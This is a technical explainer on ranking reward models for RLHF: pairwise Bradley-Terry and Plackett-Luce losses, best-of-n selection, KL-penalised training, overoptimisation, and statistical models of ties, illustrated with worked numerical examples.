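# Ranking reward models: ordering candidate answers, and whether the order survives optimisation

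## What a ranking reward model is and how it is used

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score, which should track how good the response is. Developers train a ranking reward model on comparisons. For each prompt in the training data, somebody has picked the better of two responses, and training pushes that response's score above the other's without specifying what either score should be. Developers then use the model to rank new responses, either to pick one of them or to train a language model towards responses that score well.

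Most such models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. *LLM Post-Training* (Kumar, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. Developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on good example answers, collect human judgements of its outputs, fit a reward model to those judgements, and then train the language model by reinforcement learning to produce responses that score highly. In this last step, the language model is called the policy, and the version from which training starts is called the reference policy.

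### Comparisons instead of grades

RLHF relies on a learned scorer because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an open question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats human judgements as a substitute for that formula. Developers could collect these judgements as grades, say from 1 to 5, and fit the scores to them by ordinary regression, but graders differ in strictness. When two people agree that one answer is better than another, one may grade the pair 3 and 4 and the other 2 and 5, and a model trained to reproduce the grades has to fit those habits too. A comparison records only which answer a person prefers, so it leaves those habits out.

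Xiao and Zhu (2026) make this case against grades in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, but they think regression can work well where accurate and consistent grades are cheap and plentiful. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise describes comparisons as often easier to give and more reliable than grades. In an early large project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gathered 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained their reward models on comparisons rather than graded scores.

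Raters often give more detail than the training uses. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Developers commonly reduce the answer to A or B, so a strong preference for A and a slight one become the same training label.

That label is also relative, since both responses may be wrong and the preferred one merely less so. People don't always agree on it either. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists time pressure, ambiguous questions and a liking for long or confident answers among the influences on people's choices. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers closely and checked them throughout, but the labellers agreed with the researchers only 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Even if a scorer reproduced one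 researcher's choices perfectly, its choices would differ from a colleague's on about a quarter of the pairs.

### The pairwise logistic loss

The reward model is a language model with a different last layer. The usual last layer turns the network's internal representation of a text into probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one). To score a response, developers join the prompt and response into one text and take the representation at the final token, a list of $d$ numbers. The new layer multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results. The sum is the reward $r(x, y)$ for prompt $x$ and response $y$.

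To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. For a training pair in which a person preferred $y_c$ (chosen) to $y_r$ (rejected), the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to that choice:

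$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the difference is 0.8, the probability of the observed choice is $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$, and the loss is $-\log 0.69 \approx 0.37$. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training lowers the average loss by raising $r(x,y_c)$ and lowering $r(x,y_r)$. The size of the loss gradient with respect to each score is one minus the probability, which is 0.31 for the pair in the right order and 0.69 for the pair in the wrong order. The gradient shrinks as the gap widens but never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the gap even for pairs the model already orders correctly.

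Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the result of either formula, which let Stiennon and colleagues shift the scores after training so that the human-written summaries in their data averaged 0. When people have ranked more than two responses, developers can sum the loss over all the pairs or use the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to whole rankings.

This recipe was still in use in 2025, when *Nemotron-Cascade*, a report on a family of reasoning models, described a reward model built this way from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open language model with 72 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on human preference pairs for one pass through the data because they found that longer training gave no improvement. Lambert says that one pass is the usual practice, to avoid overfitting.

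Xiao and Zhu point out that the model learns from comparisons but, once trained, scores each response by itself. This is convenient, since a hundred responses need a hundred scores instead of 4,950 pairwise comparisons. It also means that scores fitted only through their differences are used as measurements in their own right.

### Best-of-n selection

The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-n selection, which leaves the policy unchanged. The system samples $n$ responses to a prompt from the policy, scores each of them, and returns the one with the highest score. This takes more computation, because the system generates $n$ responses for every one the user reads. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query, often rely on related techniques.

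This example uses the prompt "How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk?" and four sampled responses with invented scores.

| Response | Content | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Eggs are a good source of protein. | −0.6 |
| B | Ten minutes in boiling water, then cool it in cold water. | 1.4 |
| C | Boil it for about ten minutes and chill it straight away. | 1.3 |
| D | Four confident paragraphs with headings, recommending three minutes. | 1.9 |

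The scores rank the answers D, B, C, A, so best-of-4 returns D. B scores 2.0 higher than A, so the Bradley-Terry probability that a person prefers B to A is $\sigma(2.0) \approx 0.88$. B scores only 0.1 higher than C, which gives a probability of 0.52. That seems right for two versions of the same advice. D ranks first even though it is a bad answer, since three minutes leaves the yolk runny.

Rejection sampling adds a training step to the same procedure. Developers collect the top-scoring responses to many prompts and fine-tune the policy on them, keeping either the best response to each prompt or the best responses overall. In Lambert's table of five prompts with four responses each, keeping the five highest scores overall selects two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best response scores only 0.6. But comparisons are always between responses to the same prompt,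 so, as *From Approximation to Emergence* stresses, they leave the zero point of the scale arbitrary for each prompt. Adding 0.3 to all four scores for the fifth prompt would leave every preference probability unchanged, yet that prompt's best response would then tie for the highest score in the table. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it compares only responses to the same prompt.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

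The other main use is to train the policy. In the usual loop, as Xiao and Zhu describe it, the policy generates a response to a prompt and the reward model scores it. A second network, the value model, estimates the expected reward. The update uses the difference between the reward and this estimate, called the advantage, to raise or lower the probability of the response. Over many prompts, the policy shifts towards responses that score better than expected.

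Left to itself, this process can carry the policy a long way from ordinary text, so developers subtract a penalty for distance. Stiennon and colleagues used the reward

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the current policy gives to the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Averaged over responses that the current policy writes, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is zero when the two are identical. The training therefore maximises the average score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence.

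Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its responses close to those in the reward model's training data, where the model's scores are more reliable. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with the penalty to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had learned only from examples. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still included a KL penalty in 2026.

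The objective has an exact solution, which shows what the scores do in it. The best possible policy gives each response a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Real training only approximates this. In the egg example, D scores 0.5 more than B, so the formula raises the odds of D against B, relative to the reference policy, by a factor of $e^{1} \approx 2.7$ with $\beta = 0.5$ and $e^{5} \approx 148$ with $\beta = 0.1$. Doubling all four scores leaves their order unchanged, so best-of-4 still returns D, but at $\beta = 0.5$ the optimal policy's factor in favour of D rises from 2.7 to 7.4. Reinforcement learning of this kind therefore depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, whereas best-of-n depends only on the order.

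### Size, ties and the top of the order

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the size of a score difference predicts how often people will prefer the higher-scoring response. A difference of 2.0 predicts that about 88 people in 100 will prefer it, which can be checked against real choices. If the prediction is wrong, the scores may still put responses in the right order, but the sizes of the differences, which reinforcement learning uses, are no longer meaningful.

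Some responses are equally good. B and C give the same advice, and a gap of 0.1 between their scores does little harm. But the pairwise loss has no label for "equal", and a labeller forced to choose will pick a winner. Should a scorer learn to give such pairs the same score, and can it learn this from data that contain no ties? These questions matter most when many of the candidate answers are correct.

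The order may not hold up when a system searches for high scores. Suppose the four egg responses arrive one at a time, from A to D. With $n = 1$, the user gets A, the remark about protein. With $n = 2$ or $n = 3$, the user gets B, a good answer. With $n = 4$, the user gets D, which is wrong but has the highest score of the four. As $n$ grows, the score never falls, but the quality of the answer rises and then drops.

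This is a small example of overoptimisation, in which optimising beyond some point raises the score but lowers the true reward, the quality that the score should track. Experimenters measure the true reward by asking people, checking the answer, or using a separate judge model in place of people. Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy earns higher scores on new prompts too, but the score is a flawed measure of the true reward.

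High average accuracy does little to ensure that the top-ranked response is good. A scorer could order a thousand responses to one prompt perfectly, except for putting the worst one first. It would get only 999 of the 499,500 pairs wrong. Its rank accuracy, the share of pairs in the correct order, would be 99.8%, but best-of-1000 would return the worst response in the pool.

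## Theory of the training losses: what comparisons can determine

The pairwise logistic loss turns choices into scores using an assumption about how people choose. If the assumption is right, comparisons determine the differences between scores for the same prompt, but not their zero point. If it is wrong, the fitted scores also depend on which responses the developers compared.

### From noisy judgements to Bradley-Terry

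*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) spells out the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions. The model assumes that each response to a prompt has one true value $r$, and that a labeller perceives it with a personal error $b$ added. The labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ when $r_1 + b_1 > r_2 + b_2$, and how often this happens depends on how the errors vary between labellers.

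Suppose each error independently follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve under which the chance of an error below $t$ is $\exp(-e^{-t})$. To find the chance that $y_1$ wins, take every total $t$ that $y_1$ could reach, multiply its probability density by the chance that $y_2$ stays below $t$, and integrate. Substituting $u = e^{-t}$ gives

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \int_0^\infty e^{r_1}\, e^{-u\,(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})}\, du = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

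which is the Bradley-Terry formula. Normally distributed errors lead instead to the Thurstone model of 1927, which has the cumulative normal curve in place of $\sigma$. Sun and colleagues put the popularity of the logistic version down to a better empirical fit and easier mathematics.

The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models make similar predictions when the score gap between two responses is moderate. If the Thurstone model is rescaled to match Bradley-Terry as closely as possible, both predict that a response trailing by 2 wins about 12% of the time. For a response trailing by 6, Bradley-Terry predicts a win in about one of 400 comparisons, and Thurstone in about one of 4,700. Telling the models apart would take thousands of comparisons of such pairs, so comparison data are least informative about the largest gaps.

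The derivation also shows that a gap between two scores measures the difference in quality in units of the noise in people's judgements. If every labeller's errors doubled in size, the same true values would produce choices closer to 50-50, and the fitted gaps would halve. Nearly everyone may prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, which gives a large gap for a trivial fault. An answer that half the labellers find excellent and half find dangerous may get the same score as a bland one.

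### Whole rankings: the Plackett-Luce model

The same argument works for more than two responses. With Gumbel errors, the chance that response $i$ has the highest total of all is $e^{r_i}$ divided by the sum of $e^{r_j}$ over all the candidates. The Plackett-Luce model applies this rule repeatedly. It picks a winner, removes it, picks the best of the rest, and so on to the end. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) compares the process to drawing coloured balls from an urn without putting them back. For $K$ responses numbered from best to worst, the probability of the ranking is

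$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

and the loss is its negative logarithm. With $K = 2$ there is one factor, the Bradley-Terry probability.

Three of the answers to the egg question, B, C and A, have scores of 1.4, 1.3 and −0.6. The exponentials of these scores are 4.06, 3.67 and 0.55, which add up to 8.27. B comes first with probability 4.06/8.27 = 0.490, and C then ranks above A with probability 3.67/4.22 = 0.870. The ranking B, C, A therefore has probability 0.490 × 0.870 = 0.426, and its loss is 0.85.

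| Ranking | Chance of this first choice | Chance of this second choice | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, A | 0.490 | 0.870 | 0.426 |
| C, B, A | 0.443 | 0.881 | 0.391 |
| B, A, C | 0.490 | 0.130 | 0.064 |
| C, A, B | 0.443 | 0.119 | 0.053 |
| A, B, C | 0.066 | 0.525 | 0.035 |
| A, C, B | 0.066 | 0.475 | 0.032 |

### Splitting a ranking into pairs

Developers can also break the ranking B, C, A into the pairs B over C, B over A and C over A, and add up the three pairwise losses. Statisticians call this rank-breaking. The three probabilities are 0.525, 0.881 and 0.870. Their product is 0.402, so the total loss is 0.91.

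The product differs from 0.426 because it treats the three pairs as independent contests. Such contests can end in a circle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which is impossible in a ranking. The two possible circles have a combined probability of 11% in this example.

Splitting a ranking into pairs need not take more computation. If all the pairs from one prompt stay in the same training batch, the network scores each response once and reuses the score in every pair. Nine responses make 36 pairs, which need nine passes through the network if they stay together and 72 if they are scattered over the dataset. But 36 pairs from one person's ranking are much weaker evidence than 36 judgements by different people.

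Even so, if the Plackett-Luce model holds, both losses converge on the correct score differences with enough data, because each pair in a ranking follows the Bradley-Terry model with the same scores. In the table, B comes before C in three rankings, with a combined probability of 0.426 + 0.064 + 0.035 = 0.525, which is the Bradley-Terry probability for that pair.

Splitting rankings into pairs loses precision. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) summarises the theory. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved in 2023 that the full likelihood is asymptotically more efficient than the split version, meaning that with large samples its estimates scatter less around the true scores. Lee, Yi and Oh showed that longer rankings can reduce the amount of data needed if developers choose informative responses to rank. In their experiments, however, a rank-breaking method ran faster and performed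 better than the full likelihood on the same rankings.

Katkuri and colleagues also cite a result by Xu and Kankanhalli on near-certain preferences. Suppose 99% of people prefer A to B and 99% prefer C to B. Bradley-Terry then predicts that 50% prefer A to C. If the share preferring C to B rises to 99.9%, that prediction falls to 9%, although nobody has compared A with C. Xu and Kankanhalli proved that Plackett-Luce is less sensitive to such changes than Bradley-Terry, but it is fragile too.

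Under either loss, a policy that picks the response with the highest estimated score can choose a worse response because its estimate is noisy. Suppose one good response has a true score of 0.5 and twenty mediocre responses have true scores of 0. Labellers compare the good response with a baseline 400 times, and each mediocre response with the same baseline 16 times. The standard error is about 0.1 for the good response and 0.5 for each of the others. By chance, the highest estimate among the twenty will be about 0.93, so the policy picks that response over the good one. A pessimistic policy first subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each estimate. With an allowance of two standard errors, the good response's score falls to 0.3 and the mediocre response's to about −0.07, so the policy picks the good response.

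### The missing zero point

Adding a constant $c$ to every score for a prompt leaves both the Plackett-Luce and the pairwise probabilities unchanged. In the Plackett-Luce formula, every numerator and every term in the denominator gains a factor of $e^c$, which cancels. If B, C and A scored 101.4, 101.3 and 99.4 instead, every probability in the table would stay the same, so no number of rankings of these responses could distinguish the two sets of scores.

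Listwise training doesn't fix an absolute scale, even though one ranking relates several responses at once, because a constant added to all their scores cancels. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) likewise notes that the Plackett-Luce model is invariant to additive constants. A ranking holds only information about differences between scores, which overlapping pairs also supply. For example, adding the gap between B and C to the gap between C and A gives the gap between B and A.

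By contrast, doubling all three scores raises the probability of B, C, A from 0.426 to 0.532, so the data can be used to distinguish the multiplied scores from the originals. The same is true of pairwise data, because both models fix the size of the noise in advance, so listwise training has no advantage here either.

A trained network gives each response a score, but the loss does not depend on the part of the score that all responses to a prompt share. That part comes from the network's starting weights and from how it generalises. To determine it, developers would need another kind of data, such as grades or comparisons between answers to different prompts.

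Even the differences between scores are hard to estimate one by one. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with public leaderboards that rank chatbots by people's votes. One such leaderboard had more than 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models, or over 26,000 per model. A typical preference dataset compares each response only once, so it has $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ responses, but estimating $N$ separate scores takes at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons. Reward models avoid this problem by predicting the score from the network's representation of the text, known as an embedding, so comparing two responses also helps estimate the scores of similar ones.

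Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained in this way recovers the true reward up to an additive constant as the data grow. Their guarantee is weak at realistic sizes, though. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound on the error shrinks with the number of comparisons $n$ as

$$n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)s}{(1+\alpha)s + d}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the embedding, $s$ measures how smooth the true reward is, and $\alpha$ is larger when near-certain preferences are rarer. With $d = 2{,}000$, $s = 2$ and $\alpha = 1$, the exponent is about −0.002, and halving the bound would take roughly $2^{500}$ times as much data. Reward models that work in practice presumably benefit from regularities in the embeddings that the theorem doesn't use.

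The same analysis shows that large score gaps are the hardest to measure. Underestimating a preference probability by 0.01 changes the score difference by 0.04 when the true probability is 0.50, but by 0.70 when it is 0.99. Sun and colleagues conclude that developers should compare responses that are fairly close in quality. That advice is a poor fit for a scorer meant to separate outstanding responses from typical ones, because those differ widely in quality.

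### Order consistency

Perhaps a reward model doesn't need accurate differences at all. Sun and colleagues argue that it only has to put responses in the right order, a property they call order consistency. For any two responses with true rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the learned scores $\hat r_1$ and $\hat r_2$ should satisfy

$$(\hat r_1 - \hat r_2)(r_1 - r_2) > 0$$

Any scorer that meets this condition is an increasing function of the true reward, so the response with the highest score also has the highest true reward. This argument applies better to best-of-n than to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which also depends on how much the scores differ.

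Nobody observes the true order, so Sun and colleagues also prove that, under demanding conditions, a model that agrees with noisy labels agrees with the true order. In one case their bound covers, the model must agree with 99.9% of the labels to be guaranteed 86% order accuracy, minus the share of pairs on which labellers are right less than about 99.5% of the time. The researchers on the summarisation project of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another far less often than that. The guarantee is also an average over pairs, so a scorer can meet it while ranking the worst response first.

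A reward model can learn to order answers without the Bradley-Terry loss. Sun and colleagues propose splitting each pair into two training examples, with the winner labelled "win" and the loser labelled "loss". An ordinary classifier learns to predict the label from the prompt and one response, and its output before conversion to a probability (the logit) serves as the score.

Such a classifier estimates how often a response beats a random opponent. Suppose each answer's opponents are drawn equally often from A, B and C, and an answer has a 50% chance of beating an identical copy. B then wins 63.5% of the time, C 61.5% and A 25.0%, and the logits are 0.55, 0.47 and −1.10. The order is right, but the gap between B and A has shrunk from 2.0 to 1.65, and this gap would change with different opponents.

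To compare the methods, Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 experiments with six language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters (three base models and a fine-tuned version of each) and two public datasets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. Existing open reward models served as gold reward models, which stand in for the true reward. They labelled the training pairs and scored the results. The simulated labellers made more mistakes on close pairs, with overall error rates from 5% to 38%. Each learned scorer then picked the best of 500 responses to each test prompt, and the researchers measured how much the gold score improved.

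The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry models, and their performance fell less as the labels became noisier. The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The classifiers' overall advantage is a little surprising, because the simulated labellers followed exactly the rule that the Bradley-Terry loss assumes. All the scorers were small models on top of fixed embeddings, and it isn't clear that the result carries over to developers who retrain the whole language model. Best-of-500 selection uses only the order of the scores, so the experiments can't show whether the sizes of the scores matter in other uses.

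Another set of runs compared answers to different prompts. Two samples from the same model are often about equally good, which makes them hard to label. In a worked example with normally distributed quality, labellers choose correctly on 67.5% of pairs when quality varies little relative to their skill, and on 84.3% when the variance is ten times as large. Pairing answers to different prompts widens the gaps in quality, and scorers trained on such pairs did better. The improvement was largest when the answers to each prompt were similar.

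Comparing answers to different prompts would also give those prompts' scores a common zero point. But it's hard to say how a person should judge whether a recipe is better than a proof. The gold reward models can compare any two responses because they give each one a score, but if they were trained only on same-prompt comparisons, their training data didn't determine the offset between one prompt's scores and another's.

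### When preferences don't fit the model

So far we have assumed that each response has one true value, which all labellers perceive with error. Real groups can disagree in ways that no set of values reproduces. Suppose a third of people rank three responses in the order a, b, c, another third in the order b, c, a, and the last third in the order c, a, b. Each person is consistent, but two thirds of the group prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a.

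A Bradley-Terry scorer must still rank the responses in a single order. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the best-fitting scorer then depends on the policy that generated the responses, even with unlimited data. The loss is an average over the sampled pairs, so the scorer fits common pairs closely even if this worsens its fit to rare ones.

For the three groups above, changing how often the policy writes each answer can reverse the order of the scores, even though nobody's preferences change. If the policy writes a and b 45% of the time each and c 10% of the time, minimising the expected loss gives scores of about 0.24 for a, 0 for c and −0.24 for b. If another policy writes a and b 10% of the time each and c 80% of the time, the scores become 0.48 for b, 0 for c and −0.48 for a. The second scorer predicts that 72% of people prefer b to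 a, when in fact 33% do, because most of its data are comparisons with c, which b usually wins and a usually loses.

This matters for optimisation because training a policy changes what it writes. The first scorer ranks a highest, so training makes a more common. If developers then collect new comparisons and refit the scorer, most of the comparisons involve a, and the new scorer ranks c highest because c usually beats a. Training towards c would lead the next refit to rank b highest, and the one after that to rank a highest again. Munos and colleagues note more generally that a reward model from one round of training goes out of date in the next.

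Munos and colleagues propose to learn a preference model instead, which reads both responses and predicts the share of people who prefer one to the other. With unlimited data, the prediction for a given pair doesn't depend on which policy wrote the responses, though with limited data the model will still be better on pairs like those it has seen. Such a model may not give an order, because its predicted preferences can form a cycle. Munos and colleagues therefore train towards a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For the three equal groups, this policy writes a, b and c equally often.

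### Listwise and pairwise training compared

In theory, the full likelihood makes better use of a ranking, but experiments have not shown a consistent benefit. Lee, Yi and Oh got better results by splitting their rankings. Two other comparisons, both in simulated robot control, showed no clear advantage for listwise training, though they used scorers for movements or images instead of texts.

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, built ranked lists of short movement sequences. Their method, LiRE, inserts each new sequence into a list by binary search. At each step, the simulator's true reward determined whether the new sequence was better than, worse than or equal to one already in the list. Choi and colleagues then trained scorers on the lists with either a pairwise or a listwise loss, and trained robot policies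 on the scores.

The pairwise loss led to a higher success rate than the listwise loss on five of eight tasks with 500 comparisons, and on six of eight with 1,000. The average success rates were 75% for pairwise and 67% for listwise with 500 comparisons, and 83% and 70% with 1,000. With 500 comparisons, almost the whole gap comes from one task, pressing a button behind a wall, where the pairwise version succeeded 79% of the time and the listwise version 18%. On the other seven tasks, both averaged 74%.

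For the listwise loss in these runs, Choi and colleagues gave each place in the list a target score, with equal steps between places, and trained the model to match each answer's probability of ranking first under those scores. This loss is not the full Plackett-Luce likelihood, and it assumes that neighbours in the list are always equally far apart. That assumption could explain some of the poor results.

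Collecting whole rankings helped, even though the pairwise loss performed best. With 500 comparisons and otherwise the same pairwise training, pairs taken from ranked lists gave an average success rate of 75%, compared with 54% for pairs sampled independently. A list of $M$ sequences implies $M(M-1)/2$ pairs but takes only about $M \log M$ questions to build.

In the same experiments, Choi and colleagues also replaced $e^r$ with $r$ in the Bradley-Terry formula, so that the preference probability became $r_1/(r_1+r_2)$. In principle this keeps the order of movement sequences but stretches the gaps among the high scores. The average success rate rose from 46% to 75%, and from 75% to 81% after much longer training of the scorer. The change also affects how the network learns, so this isn't a clean test of whether the sizes of the scores matter, but it is evidence against assuming that every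 order-preserving change of the scores is harmless in reinforcement learning.

Katkuri and colleagues tested the actual Plackett-Luce likelihood. They had GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that can read images, rank three, four or five pictures of a simulated robot arm by progress on a task. They trained one scorer on each ranking as a whole and another on the pairs it implies, with the same number of queries. They trained a third on single pairs. The table gives the resulting robot policies' success rates in per cent, averaged over five runs.

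| Task | 3 images: whole / split | 4 images: whole / split | 5 images: whole / split | Single pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 74 / 83 | 86 / 84 | 81 / 89 | 89 |
| Close a door | 40 / 44 | 48 / 52 | 54 / 47 | 39 |
| Press a button | 22 / 36 | 41 / 45 | 26 / 7 | 38 |

The split version did better in six of the nine matched comparisons. Katkuri and colleagues emphasise the comparison with five images and the button, where the full likelihood reached 26% and the split version 7%. The p-value for that difference is 0.045 before correction for the number of tests and 0.405 after. None of the other eight differences came close to significance. With standard errors of up to 22 percentage points, five runs per condition could have detected only a very large effect.

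There is even less evidence for language models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls listwise reward models a natural fit for reinforcement learning methods that sample and rank a group of responses to each prompt. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits a linear Plackett-Luce model to rankings of language-model responses, using each response's scores on a written rubric as features. The model's rankings agree with those of neural reward models about as well as the neural models agree with one another for Gemma and Qwen, but less well for GPT-OSS, with rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.45. Because this compares a rubric-based scorer with neural ones, it does not show whether splitting the same rankings into pairs would have worked as well.

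## Equal answers: models of ties and experiments with them

The Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models cannot represent the judgement that neither response is better, though people often make it. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two chatbots' answers and can declare a draw. Roughly 30–40% of the votes in each set were draws. Developers who train with the pairwise logistic loss must decide how to handle tied pairs, and their choice affects what the scores mean.

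### Ties in a loss that needs a winner

Responses B and C to the egg question give the same advice. Suppose a labeller has to choose and picks B. The loss for this pair is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.13 when B's score is 2 higher, so training widens a gap that should be zero. If many people judged the pair, about half would pick C, and the opposing labels would cancel out. But most preference datasets have only one judgement per pair, so the labels cancel out only if the network generalises across similar pairs instead of memorising each label.

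A false gap between two equally good answers does little harm in best-of-n, because the user gets a good answer either way. It matters more in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the result depends on the size of the gaps. If the false gaps follow some feature of the text, such as length, the policy learns to produce that feature. Prompts with several correct answers are common enough that RewardBench 2, a public benchmark, has a Ties category for them.

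Developers often drop tied pairs. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites the Llama 3 team, which discarded pairs of similar responses. Dropping ties avoids arbitrary labels but also discards evidence that the two scores should be close.

Another option is to count a tie as half a win for each response. If $d$ is the score gap, the loss becomes

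$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-d)$$

which is lowest at $d = 0$. Labelling ties at random has the same effect on average, with more noise. When B leads C by 2, a random label for B widens the gap with a gradient of 0.12, and a random label for C narrows it with a gradient of 0.88. The half-win loss narrows it with a gradient of 0.38 every time.

### The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models

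Two older statistical models give ties a separate probability. Both use the worth of a response, $\pi_i = e^{r_i}$, which is the exponential of its score. A response with four times the worth of another has a score $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ higher.

Rao and Kupper reasoned in 1967 that judges can't perceive very small differences. In their model, a judge perceives the true score gap plus logistic noise, the same noise that leads to Bradley-Terry. The judge picks a winner only if the perceived gap exceeds a threshold $\eta$ in one direction or the other, and otherwise declares a tie. With $\nu = e^{\eta}$, this gives

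$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{\pi_1}{\pi_1 + \nu\pi_2}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\nu^2-1)\,\pi_1\pi_2}{(\pi_1+\nu\pi_2)(\nu\pi_1+\pi_2)}$$

Davidson started in 1970 from Luce's choice axiom. Applied to pairs, it requires the chances that $y_1$ wins and that $y_2$ wins to be in the ratio $\pi_1 : \pi_2$, even when judges may declare ties. Davidson added the condition that the chance of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. The result is

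$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{\pi_1}{\pi_1+\pi_2+\delta\sqrt{\pi_1\pi_2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\delta\sqrt{\pi_1\pi_2}}{\pi_1+\pi_2+\delta\sqrt{\pi_1\pi_2}}$$

Setting $\nu = 1$ or $\delta = 0$ removes ties and gives the Bradley-Terry model. The table compares the two models at $\delta = 1$ and $\nu = 2$, where both give the same probabilities for equal responses.

| Worth of the two responses | Model | First wins | Second wins | Tie |
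|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Davidson | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 1 | Rao-Kupper | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 and 1 | Davidson | 4/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 |
| 4 and 1 | Rao-Kupper | 2/3 | 1/9 | 2/9 |

Dropping ties has different effects under the two models. Under Davidson, the remaining wins are in the ratio 4 to 1, so a Bradley-Terry fit still gives the correct gap of 1.39. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) lists this among the model's main attractions. Under Rao-Kupper, the ratio is 6 to 1, and the fitted gap is too large, at 1.79. Counting ties as half-wins makes the gap too small under both models: 0.92 under Davidson and 1.25 under Rao-Kupper.

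In all these cases the stronger response still scores higher, so only the size of the gap is distorted. Firth and colleagues describe a case in which the order is guaranteed. If every item is compared with every other item equally often, ranking them by points (two for a win and one for a tie) gives the same order as the Davidson model for any $\delta$. Preference datasets for reward models are far from balanced in this way.

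The probability of a tie falls as the gap grows, and it falls much faster under Rao-Kupper. With the same parameters and a worth ratio of 100 to 1, Davidson predicts a tie 9% of the time and Rao-Kupper 1.5%. A labelled tie is therefore stronger evidence against a large gap under Rao-Kupper. By Chen and colleagues' gradient formulas, which use parameters at which equal responses tie half the time, a tied pair with a gap of 2 gets a gradient that narrows the gap, of size 0.67 under Rao-Kupper and 0.23 under Davidson.

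### Ties in longer lists

Firth and colleagues extend Davidson's model to lists. The Davidson-Luce model assigns a weight to every set of responses that could share first place. For a set $T$ of $t$ responses, the weight is

$$\delta_t \Big(\prod_{i \in T}\pi_i\Big)^{1/t}, \qquad \delta_1 = 1$$

and the probability of that outcome is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Each size of tie has its own parameter. For a full ranking, the model removes the winner or tied winners and repeats the step with the rest, as Plackett-Luce does.

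Answers B, C and A have scores of 1.4, 1.3 and −0.6. Counting ties, there are seven possible outcomes for first place. With $\delta_2 = \delta_3 = 1$, B wins alone with probability 0.24, C wins alone with probability 0.22, B and C tie for first with probability 0.23, and all three tie with probability 0.12. A list of eight answers has 255 possible outcomes and seven tie parameters, and estimating those parameters well requires many observed ties of each size.

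### Experiments with constructed ties

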